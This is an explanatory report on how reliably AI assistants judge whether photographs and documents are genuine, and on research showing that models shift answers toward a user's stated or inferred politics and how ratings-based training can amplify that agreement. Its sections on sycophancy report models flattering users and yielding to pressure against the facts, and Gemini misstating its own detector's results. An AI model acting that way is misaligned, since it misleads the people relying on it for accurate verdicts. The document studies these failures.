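Watermark checks can expose AI-generated images, but they also miss some. In July 2026 a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely on Reddit and X until fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) also includes a small test by its reporter. Gemini recognised a cropped image from Google's generator but missed one from ChatGPT. OpenAI's checker recognised a ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it, although SynthID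 should in principle survive a screenshot.

Documents are even harder to verify than images. A forger can type a fake police memo without any AI, which leaves no watermark to find. If a chatbot did write the memo, its wording might carry a watermark, but OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from October 2026, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to detection first. For now, anyone checking a leaked memo has to rely mostly on who released it, whether other records support it and whether the police force that supposedly wrote it confirms it.

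### One photograph, three readings

In January 2026, Gemini gave three incompatible accounts of one picture, an arrest photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong that the White House had posted with tears added. The original, which Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted about half an hour earlier, shows her looking composed, according to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026).

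Reporters at The Intercept uploaded the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and Noem's original to Gemini, and asked it to check for SynthID. Gemini replied that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the White House picture and the cropped copy, and that Noem's version appeared to be the original. After The Intercept published this finding, Google said it couldn't reproduce it, so the reporters tried again. This time Gemini didn't mention SynthID, called the White House picture an authentic photograph and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic. Less than an hour later, it said a SynthID check showed no sign of Google's AI. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) could not establish whether the first answer was a false alarm or the last one missed a real watermark, and Google never explained the discrepancy.

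There was little doubt about the picture. Image search tools showed that Noem's version had appeared online first. Levy Armstrong's lawyer said he was there and she did not cry, and a White House spokesman responded to questions by promising more memes. Finding the earlier copy settled the matter, and would have for a user of either party.

Part of the problem may be that Gemini's users don't see the detector's output. When Google added the feature in November 2025, Kohli and Richardson (2025) explained in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Gemini would check for the watermark and also use "its own reasoning" in its reply. Users therefore read a reply written by a language model, which may omit the detector's result or misstate it.

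In *Warning*, a July 2026 article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk reported that Gemini gave contradictory verdicts on the same video in different chats. He made an AI image and an AI video with Gemini, took a real photograph and a real video, and tested them in pairs in four separate chats. Each time, Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file when he asked about the second. When the real photograph came first, Gemini cleared the AI image too, and when the AI image came first, it reported a watermark in the real photograph. Google announced a fix on 16 July, and Lead Stories' own tests appeared to confirm it.

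This fault does not obviously explain the Levy Armstrong case, because Gemini's first reply to The Intercept distinguished the altered files from the original. But both cases matter when people compare screenshots. Ruth and Glenn could have gotten opposite answers about the same file because one of them had checked another picture earlier in the chat, and each would probably have suspected political bias.

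### How often assistants are wrong when nobody presses them

The Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Of 280 answers, only 14 correctly identified the place, date and photographer. GPT-5, the best of the seven, did so just over a quarter of the time. Every model called at least one real photograph AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. Sometimes a model accepted a screenshot of a photograph but rejected the downloaded file, or the reverse. Because all ten photographs were genuine, the test doesn't measure how often the chatbots would accept a fake.

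Tan and colleagues tested how often AI models and people mistake real photographs for fakes and fakes for real photographs. They collected 200 real photographs of the sort people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had six image generators imitate each one. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL then judged all 1,400 images, and 136 members of the public judged 20 each. The models never called a real photograph fake in 800 judgments, but they caught only 44% of the fakes on average, and only 5.9% of those made by Gemini 3 Pro Image, the most convincing generator. People caught 65% of the fakes but also called 36% of the real photographs fake.

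The models Tan and colleagues tested accepted all 200 real photographs, while the 2025 chatbots rejected some real ones. This may be partly because the models were newer and the photographs showed subjects such as dented cars rather than war zones. Another likely reason is that the models had no web search, whereas the Tow Center's chatbots often called a picture fake after failing to find it online. The models may also have seen some of the 200 photographs in training, since these came from public datasets and web searches.

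The models' stated confidence was misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it rated it 7. Its explanations were little more useful, since 96% of its "real" verdicts came with a stock reason, such as natural lighting or the absence of visible AI artefacts, that would fit almost any photograph. Asking a second assistant wouldn't have helped much either, because all four models missed the same 39% of the fakes, about four times as many as if their errors had been independent.

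Receipts were the closest thing to documents in the study. People wrongly rejected 51% of the real ones, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper. Gemini 3 Flash correctly judged 90% of the receipts, real and fake together, its best result in any category. But the study included nothing like a leaked memo, which lacks a receipt's familiar layout and simple sums.

In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported on a trial of AI assistants with political material. Since February its reporters had put neutrally worded questions to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their own fact-checks, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. In 14 of the 33 errors made before the fact-check was published, the assistant accepted an AI-generated or edited item as real, including a picture of an "anti-Reform" rally in Wigan and a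 video of Keir Starmer. In another ten, it gave the wrong place, date or event for footage. Only one error involved dismissing real footage as AI-generated, but fact-checkers mostly investigate false claims, so there were few chances to make that mistake.

One error involved a genuine document, a notice that Manchester City Council had published about a lease. Grok wrongly treated it as evidence that preparations for what became "Number 10 North" had begun before Andy Burnham was elected to Parliament.

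Full Fact found 39 errors but did not report how many questions it asked, so its results can't give an error rate. OpenAI objected that the trial used a developer interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and that it supplied links to posts instead of the files themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But by then Full Fact's articles were online for Gemini to find. Several models gave correct answers once the fact-checks appeared, although Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to describe real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Ruth and Glenn ask on the evening after the protest, before anyone has published a fact-check.

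Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, came closer to that situation. They tested models on 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, many with images or videos, and blocked any source published after the claim. Half the claims were acceptable as presented, and the rest were false, misleading or attached to the wrong picture. The table gives the percentage of claims that each model correctly classified as acceptable, unacceptable or uncertain.

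| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 60 |

Search made a large difference to some models and little to others. Without it, models made more errors about events after their training data ended, including on text-only claims, which suggests that they partly relied on memory to judge older claims. These percentages measure verdicts on the whole claim, including the caption, not just on whether the picture is genuine. Newer models such as GPT-6.1 or Gemini 4 may well do better than those tested.

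Many of the models in this test leaned toward calling claims unacceptable. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost all its errors on sound claims. In the study by Tan and colleagues, its predecessor Gemini 3 Pro instead accepted most fakes as real. The materials differ too much for a strict comparison, but a model with little evidence seems to fall back on a default answer that depends on how the question is framed. It may lean toward yes when asked "Is this image real?" and toward no when asked "Is this viral claim true?"

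### What the picture shows and what the model expects

Before a model can judge a photograph, it has to report correctly what is in it, and it sometimes reports what it expected to find. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied when this happens. They showed eleven open models pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where most people would expect a parrot. They measured the strength of each expectation by asking the question without the picture, and varied the picture's clarity by adding blur or noise. Then they fitted an equation:

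log-odds of following the picture = a × log(clarity) − b × expectation + c

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets separate influences be added. The weights a and b show how much clarity and expectation matter, and c is a constant. For ten of the eleven models, a clearer picture and a weaker expectation each made the model more likely to answer from the picture. The two effects were independent, so blur reduced the picture's influence whether the expectation was weak or strong. In the seven analyses that controlled picture size, the heaviest blur cut the share of answers that followed the picture by 20 to 48 percentage points. In a smaller test, clarity also mattered for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

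But clarity and expectation together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation in the models' answers to pictures the researchers had held back for testing. The equation therefore can't predict what an assistant will report about a particular picture, such as the Market Square photograph.

In the same experiments, blurring only the object that contradicted the model's expectation usually weakened the picture's influence more than blurring everything else. When the whole picture was heavily blurred, restoring that object alone made answers follow the picture 10 to 35 percentage points more often. Sharpening the object in a clear picture did not help. In the Market Square photograph, the crucial detail may be that the demonstrator's raised hands are empty. If compression has blurred them, a model that expects people in clashes with police to be holding something may report a bottle. Some of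 the models also shrink every picture to 224 or 336 pixels, so a detail that Ruth can see on her screen may be lost.

AI models can rely more on accompanying text when a picture is unclear. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open models a picture and a written passage that supported different answers to the same question. Increasing the blur in the picture moved the models toward the passage's answer. With images of documents, mild blur was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B from the picture's answer to the passage's, presumably because small print quickly becomes unreadable. A photograph of a leaked memo could easily be that blurry after passing through several phones.

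Barua and colleagues predicted the models' preferences much better than Vankadaru and DuTell did, accounting for 69 to 86% of the variation. They measured how strongly each model favoured an answer when it was given only the picture or only the passage, then based their prediction on a weighted sum of the two. The models blended the two sources instead of just following the stronger one, so text could influence the answer even when the picture was the better evidence.

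Neither experiment included a user with a political opinion, and a model may treat a remark from Glenn differently from a passage that describes the picture. But if it treats them similarly, the effect of the remark will depend on how much other evidence the assistant has. If "this is obviously fake, right?" cuts the odds that the photograph is genuine to a third, an assistant that had found the original on a news agency's website and was 99% sure would still be 97% sure. An assistant that had only the pixels, and put the chance at 50%, would drop to 25% and tell Glenn that the picture is probably fake. The second assistant had what sycophancy researchers call a small truth margin, meaning that it barely preferred the correct answer before anyone pressed it. On the evening after the protest, the assistant has little more than the pixels, because there is no earlier copy, signed record or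 press coverage to find.

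## How an assistant picks up a user's politics, and what then changes

When an assistant has little more than the pixels to go on, anything else in the conversation may affect its verdict, including signs of what Ruth and Glenn think of the police. They can give such signs without stating their politics. The table gives invented examples of six ways their politics could reach the assistant along with the Market Square photograph.

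| Route | Ruth | Glenn |
|---|---|---|
| Stated affiliation | "I'm a progressive. Is this photo real?" | "I'm a conservative. Is this photo real?" |
| Opinion about the picture | "This is clearly real, isn't it?" | "This is obviously fake, right?" |
| Loaded wording | "Is this photo of police attacking a protester real?" | "Is this photo of police restraining a rioter real?" |
| Dialect or language | She writes like a group that mostly leans left | He writes like a group that mostly leans right |
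| Memory or a long chat | A stored note says that she organises protests | A stored note says that he volunteers for a police benevolent fund |
| The model's own guess | She writes only "Is this real?" | He writes only "Is this real?" |

Dialect can affect a model's output, though users rarely think of it as information about themselves. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) summarises earlier research in which models did worse on several tasks, or recommended harsher criminal sentences, when the text was in African American Vernacular English. The choice of language can also matter. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) cites comparisons across languages in which some models gave answers closer to official state positions.

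Models are also fairly good at guessing people's politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models could do so reliably from forum posts, even when the posts were not about politics. Accuracy improved when the researchers combined the guesses from several posts by the same person, so a long chat history probably reveals more than a single message.

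### When users state their politics

Researchers often measure a model's political lean by giving it a questionnaire, and these tests usually place leading models on the left. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether the result depends on who seems to be asking. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

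The questions came from the Political Compass Test, from a Pew Research Center quiz, and from 1,540 Pew survey items for which the researchers knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. For each survey item, they calculated how far the model's answer was from each party's answers on the answer scale. They then repeated the 500 items that most divided the parties, adding a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', from the lowest of the six models to the highest.

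| Stated identity of the user | Items on which the answer was closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models switched from mostly Democratic to mostly Republican answers when a sentence identified the user as a conservative Republican. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, that sentence moved answers an average of 0.081 toward Republicans, while the progressive sentence moved them 0.010 toward Democrats. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged in three more runs, the shift toward Democrats vanished, while the shift toward Republicans barely changed.

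A model could interpret "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. The researchers accept that this probably explains part of the effect, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Answers also moved right, though by less, when the user claimed only to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Claiming to be a university researcher studying AI made almost no difference, so the models weren't just reacting to users introducing themselves.

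### Identity and opinion, separately and together

Glenn may reveal who he is, what he thinks of the photograph, or both. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They used GPT-4.1 to write 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. Thirteen models commented on each item under four conditions: no information about the user, a profile of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, and both. Three judge models scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

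All 13 models shifted toward the side they associated with the profile, although the user had said nothing about the issue. But the models that shifted most in response to profiles often shifted least in response to opinions. The table gives the difference in average score between right-wing and left-wing versions of each cue for three of the models.

| Model | Profile only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
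| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi-K2.5's verdicts shifted strongly toward the politics suggested by the user's identity but away from the user's stated opinions. Across the 13 models, the rankings on these two measures had a correlation of −0.76. A test based only on remarks like "this is obviously fake" would therefore make Kimi-K2.5 look resistant to sycophancy, and would not show how its verdict might change when Glenn mentions his volunteering.

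Together, the two cues shifted answers by 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, which is close to the larger of the two separate shifts and less than their sum of 6.6 to 10.5 points. If this holds for photographs, and Glenn has already said he thinks the picture is fake, adding that he is conservative would change the assistant's answer little. When the cues conflicted, identity sometimes outweighed opinion. Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right when a user with a conservative profile expressed a left-wing opinion. These figures are rough because the judges agreed less with one another when both cues were present.

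The slant was also harder to spot when the model had only a profile of the user than when it had the user's opinion. With no information about the user, the judges marked 18% of comments as treating one position as the only defensible one, compared with 30% with a profile and 38% with an opinion. The shares marked as leaving out one side's facts were 9%, 20% and 28%, respectively.

Fu and colleagues' set-up probably encouraged the models to adapt to the user. The researchers asked for an opinion and introduced the profile as the background of the user the model was helping, whereas Glenn wants a verdict and may have mentioned his volunteering for another reason. They also gave five of the models a political persona of their own. This changed where those models' comments started on the scale but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's cues moved them, so giving a model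 a side seems to be different from telling it the user's side.

### Loaded words and assumptions

Ruth and Glenn may also reveal their politics through the words they use for the people in the picture. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Framing the Narrative* with POLI-SHIFT, a set of questions on ten divisive topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in their contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants".

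Among seven models whose weights anyone can download, changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs. For three closed models, the figure was 4.2%. On multiple-choice questions, however, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did so in at most 0.9%.

Other questions contained an assumption, for instance that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. Answers to opposing versions differed by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 points for contested terms. The researchers caution that a model may be agreeing with the assumption without changing its position on the policy.

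For the Market Square photograph, that distinction matters less. By using the word "rioter", Glenn signals which side he is on, but he also makes a claim about what the person was doing. If the assistant repeats the word, it has accepted part of his account of the picture, even if it then tells him the file is genuine. The same applies to Ruth's word "attacking" and her account.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also supplied user profiles. Switching the profile from conservative to liberal changed answers by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the questions with profiles, and failed more often when the user was conservative. If an assistant gave Ruth a verdict but declined to give Glenn one, it would also be treating them differently,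 but this wouldn't show up in a study that counted only verdicts.

### Memory and long conversations

In everyday use, an assistant may have to work out a user's politics from weeks of unrelated questions. Jain and colleagues studied this with 38 American college students, who used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks and sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then had GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 explain possible government policies on ten political topics, with and without each student's conversation history. The students used a four-point scale to rate how closely each explanation matched their views. They also rated the models' guesses about their politics, and 71% found GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses at least somewhat accurate, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4's.

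Having the history alone did not bring the explanations significantly closer to the students' views. The explanations matched better only when the model had inferred those views correctly. A very accurate guess was associated with a match about 0.4 points higher than no guess for Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.24 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini. So if Glenn has only ever asked about gardening, his history may give the assistant nothing political to mirror. The evidence is not conclusive, because the students rated both the guesses and the explanations, and someone who readily recognises themselves in a chatbot's output might rate both highly.

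Long conversations can make a model more agreeable even when they contain nothing about the user. In a separate test on personal advice, Jain and colleagues gave models unrelated conversations from a public dataset. This raised the share of replies that found no fault with the user by 15 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A summary of the user drawn from their real conversations raised the share by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but had no significant effect on GPT 5.1.

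Many assistants store such summaries and consult them in later chats. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where a stored belief or political stance sways an answer that should be neutral and factual. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers put partisan statements into ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asked eight questions on unrelated topics. The answers still varied with the politics the statements implied.

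Memory can also affect which sources an assistant cites. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested six models as agents that carry out tasks such as searching the web. A note in memory that the user was a Republican moved the first three cited sources to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The effect was statistically significant only for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Notes that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker had no significant effect, so the models did not seem to infer politics from a job. If an assistant searched for coverage of the Market Square protest, a similar shift could give Ruth and Glenn different reports to judge the photograph by.

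### Why conservative cues may have more effect

If conservative cues generally have more effect than progressive ones, Glenn could sway an assistant more easily than Ruth. But the eight-to-one result has several possible explanations.

One possible explanation is a ceiling effect. The models already gave Democratic answers to most questions, so a progressive user could not move them much further left. Verdicts on photographs could show the same pattern. Suppose an assistant with no information about the user puts the chance that the Market Square picture is genuine at 95%, and each user's politics changes the odds by a factor of three in the direction that user wants. Ruth's politics raises the figure to 98%, while Glenn's lowers it to 86%. Glenn appears to have more than twice as much influence, even though the assistant is equally responsive to both. If the picture showed a demonstrator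 striking an officer, Ruth would appear to have more influence, because her politics would then lower the figure.

Törnberg and Schimmel also propose that the models make assumptions about a user who reveals nothing. If a model already assumes that this person wants a progressive answer, "I'm a progressive Democrat" adds little information. To test this, they had each model first predict which answer the user wanted to hear on the 30 most divisive survey items, then give its own. With no information about the user, the models chose the answer that Democrats preferred 75% of the time. That rose to 87% for a progressive Democrat and fell to 19% for a conservative Republican. In a separate test, the models described the likely user as a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their replies, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

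This shows that a model does not necessarily treat a question without personal details as neutral. It is weaker evidence that an imagined progressive user causes the left-wing answers. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed the likely user at 3.9 on average, close to the midpoint. Describing the user as "an ordinary American" or a retiree also moved answers only about 0.03 to the right on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican on the same items. If the models had been giving left-wing answers mainly to please an academic, the retiree description should have made more difference. A model's account of what a user wants also may not reflect how it produces its answer.

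Training could also have made models respond differently to the two sides. Törnberg and Schimmel reject the idea that it made them resist conservative cues, because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). This is modest support, since there were only six models, and a model that starts further left has to move further to reach the same conservative answer. The experiment also can't rule out that training made models especially accommodating to conservatives.

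Other experiments show less consistent asymmetries. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, a note that the user was a Democrat moved cited sources left by less than a third as much as a note that the user was a Republican moved them right. The sources already leaned left, which again suggests they had little room to move further that way. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, where each news item had evidence for both sides, the most changeable models moved by up to 9 points for right-wing profiles and 7 for left-wing ones. The experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the reverse. Terms and assumptions from the side that liberals usually favour moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline, compared with 0.23 points for those from the other side.

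These experiments used different cues, so we can't compare their figures directly. But together they make it unlikely that models always follow conservatives more readily. The model's starting position and the topic of the question both seem to matter, so the eight-to-one ratio is a poor guide to how Ruth and Glenn would fare.

### Questions with a correct answer

The largest effects are on questions of opinion, where a model can adapt its answer to the user without contradicting any fact. These effects may not carry over to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a photograph is genuine. The evidence on how a user's identity affects factual answers is weaker and more mixed.

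Kearney and colleagues took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and placed each one before 132 yes-or-no questions on politically charged topics. They compared the answers that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave after conversations with different groups of people. Both models gave more conservative answers to older users than to younger ones. They also gave more liberal answers to women than to men, and to Hispanic users than to white users.

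The average differences were small. For gender and ethnicity they were around 0.1 or less in log-odds, and a change of 0.1 would move a 50% probability only to about 52.5%. The researchers didn't compare users by their politics, so the study can't show whether answers moved toward what each person believed. Many of the questions also have no settled answer, such as whether measures like assault weapon bans significantly reduce mass shootings.

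An assistant can also give people different facts that are all true. For *ConsistencyAI*, in November 2025, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, describing the user as one of 100 invented Americans. They measured how similar the replies were by converting them into numbers that represent their meaning. The average similarity was 0.86, where 1 means identical, and individual models ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok-4.

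Some of that variation would occur even if the user stayed the same. To check for this, the researchers asked each model one question 100 times on behalf of a single invented person. In 20 of the 25 models, replies varied more between people than across the repeats for that one person. But when the researchers compared only the names of people, organisations and places in the replies, this was true of just 14 models. The check covered a single topic, so it can't establish how much the user's identity mattered on the other 14 topics.

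Ruth and Glenn hear different true statements about the Market Square photograph, and something similar happened when users asked Qwen3-Max whether the US-Mexico border is secure. It began some replies with facts about enforcement and others with facts about geography. The users who got the enforcement facts were 39 years old on average, and the others 21. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes similar differences in emphasis. When the researchers varied the user's identity, replies about healthcare had much the same content in a different order, and described Republican priorities as "market-based solutions" in one case and "lowering costs" in another.

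The user's nationality had little consistent effect in *Poli-Bias*. Abboud and colleagues gave seven open models invented legal scenarios in which one country's forces committed a crime against another's people. The user was a law student from one of the two countries. Responses favoured the user's country in 12 to 33% of comparisons, depending on the model, and went against it in 7 to 23%. The net shift toward the user's country was 0.03 to 0.12 on an index from −1 to 1 and was statistically significant only for Qwen3.5-397B.

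Swapping the two countries' roles had a clearer effect. In 5,600 pairs of otherwise identical scenarios, all seven models treated rival countries less evenly than invented countries or countries with no recent conflict. This resembles a fixed lean more than sycophancy, because the difference depends on whom the question is about. Similarly, an assistant could judge pictures of police and pictures of protesters by different standards while giving Ruth and Glenn the same answer.

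None of these tests of factual and legal questions told a model the user's party and then asked it about an established fact. They therefore don't show whether the large effects of a user's stated politics on a model's opinions would shrink or disappear when the question is whether a photograph is real.

The results differ when the assistant knows what the user believes about the fact itself. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of models on conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and moral questions. The models agreed with those misconceptions up to 40% more often when the conversations were stored in a memory system than when they stayed in the model's context. The main cause seemed to be that the memory systems kept short extracts of what the user had said and dropped the context that corrected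 it. If Glenn once called another protest photograph staged and the assistant showed him that it was genuine, the assistant's memory might keep only his claim.

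## Why a user's belief changes the answer, and when it should

Suppose Glenn writes "this is obviously fake" under the Market Square photograph, and an assistant that would otherwise have called it genuine agrees with him. Training may have taught the model that agreement earns approval. Or the model may have treated Glenn's remark as evidence about the photograph and given it too much weight. Both could be true, but they call for different remedies. An assistant shouldn't flatter Glenn, but if it ignored everything users told it, it would be of little use to someone who was in the square when the photograph was taken.

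### How training can strengthen agreement

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that raters preferred agreement even after controlling for how truthful the answers were. Selecting answers to satisfy a model of those preferences could also increase some forms of sycophancy. These findings left open how a modest bias in the ratings becomes a stronger tendency in the assistant, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes mathematically.

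Developers call the model that predicts raters' choices a reward model. In an idealised version, training against its scores multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β measures how hard the training pushes the assistant away from where it started, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another, this gives:

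new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(β × score gap)

The score gap is the agreeing score minus the correcting score. Suppose β and the gap are both 1. An assistant that agreed with Glenn 40% of the time before this training would agree 64% of the time afterwards, but one that agreed 2% of the time would rise only to 5%. The same bias in the scores therefore shifts the assistant's answers most where it was undecided before training, as it often is about a new photograph.

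The gap comes from comparisons in which a rater chooses between an answer that agrees with a mistaken user and one that corrects the user. A few emphatic rejections of agreement can outweigh many mild preferences for it. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth the flattery is so blatant that 99% of raters reject it. Raters then prefer agreement 54% of the time overall, yet a reward model that fits their choices exactly would score correction slightly higher on average. Correction loses this advantage when raters can't recognise the falsehood, as with a picture of a protest they didn't attend.

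Recruiting raters from both political sides wouldn't solve the problem. Shapira and colleagues point out that the bias they describe favors whatever the user believes, so it can exist on both sides of the same issue. If Ruth's supporters reward "genuine" and Glenn's reward "fake", the ratings may show no political lean and still train the assistant to agree with whoever is asking. The researchers also suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. They did not test this, but the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots collect ratings from the person who asked.

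To see how common the gap is, they took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that did not, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had an assistant write several responses and keep the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more responses made the assistant more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

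Optimising for ratings can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on what the reward model has learned. The experiment used trivia and similar questions, so we don't know how often reward models favour agreement about disputed images. The mathematics also assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has.

### Weak knowledge or strong pressure

A tendency to agree doesn't explain why an assistant gives way over one picture and holds firm over another. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separate two quantities that determine the outcome. One is the truth margin, which they measure before anyone presses the model:

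truth margin = log(probability of the correct answer) − log(probability of the wrong answer)

The push is how much a user's remark reduces the margin. The answer changes only when the push is larger than the margin.

Suppose Glenn says "this is obviously fake" about two genuine photographs. The easy one appeared on a news agency's website with the photographer's name. The hard one is the Market Square picture, which the assistant has only as a compressed copy. The table uses invented figures to show how a moderate push of 1.5 and a strong push of 4.5 change how likely the assistant thinks each photograph is to be genuine.

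| Photograph | Before the remark | After a push of 1.5 | After a push of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 92% | 35% |
| Hard | 60% | 25% | 2% |

The moderate push changes only the verdict on the hard photograph. This assistant would therefore look very sycophantic in a test of only hard photographs and immune in a test of only easy ones. If the same remark pushed a more sensitive assistant by 4.5, that assistant would change its verdict on both photographs. Testing only the hard photograph wouldn't distinguish the two assistants, because both would switch to "fake." Better search tools might be enough to help the first assistant, but the second needs to become less sensitive to what users say.

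De Marez and colleagues measured both quantities in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a choice between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. They kept only the questions on which the model had shown that it knew the correct answer and preferred it to the wrong one. Then they added one remark at a time. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer.

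| Remark added to the question | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| The user believes the wrong answer but is very unsure | 17% |
| The user is very sure of the wrong answer | 47% |
| A majority favours the wrong answer | 21% |
| A random person vouches for the wrong answer | 46% |
| An expert supports the wrong answer | 55% |
| The user offers money for the wrong answer | 33% |
| The user says who they are but endorses no answer | under 1% |

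Glenn's politics might matter even if he gave no opinion. The identities in the last row were a child, an undergraduate, a PhD and a professor, and none of these indicates which answer the user hopes for. Glenn's support for the police does, and political profiles alone have shifted models' answers on matters of opinion. The last row therefore doesn't show that a conservative or progressive identity would be as harmless as a professor's.

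De Marez and colleagues also found that training can make a model harder to sway. They compared 23 models with versions that had their developers' full further training, which usually includes learning from ratings. On identical questions, the share of answers that switched fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. The trained versions had much larger truth margins, but they were no less sensitive to pressure after the researchers adjusted for their wider range of scores. The benefit was reliable only in larger models, and training sometimes made smaller ones switch considerably more often.

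This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on ratings simply makes models flatter users. But the studies made different comparisons. Shapira and colleagues looked at the final stage of training and found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than a version that had only learned from example answers. De Marez and colleagues looked at all of a developer's further training. That training could make a model surer of the truth overall even if its last stage also rewards agreement.

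A larger margin isn't always better, either. De Marez and colleagues note that training a model to be less overconfident may shrink the margin that protects it from pressure. An honest assistant should be unsure about a photograph taken an hour ago, but that uncertainty also makes it easier for Glenn's remark to sway it.

### The wording of a claim

Small changes in how a user words a belief can alter its effect on a model's answer. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families on 42,608 factual questions. They asked each question alone, then with a correct or an incorrect opinion worded in 21 ways.

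The most damaging wording included the model in the opinion: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this wording cut average accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert was the second most damaging, cutting accuracy by 16 points. The user's stated confidence also affected accuracy. But telling the model that the user would evaluate its response, or asking it not to let the user down, added almost nothing to the effect of the opinion itself. Seo and colleagues caution that "we" may change the task, because the model could treat the prompt as a scenario to continue in character.

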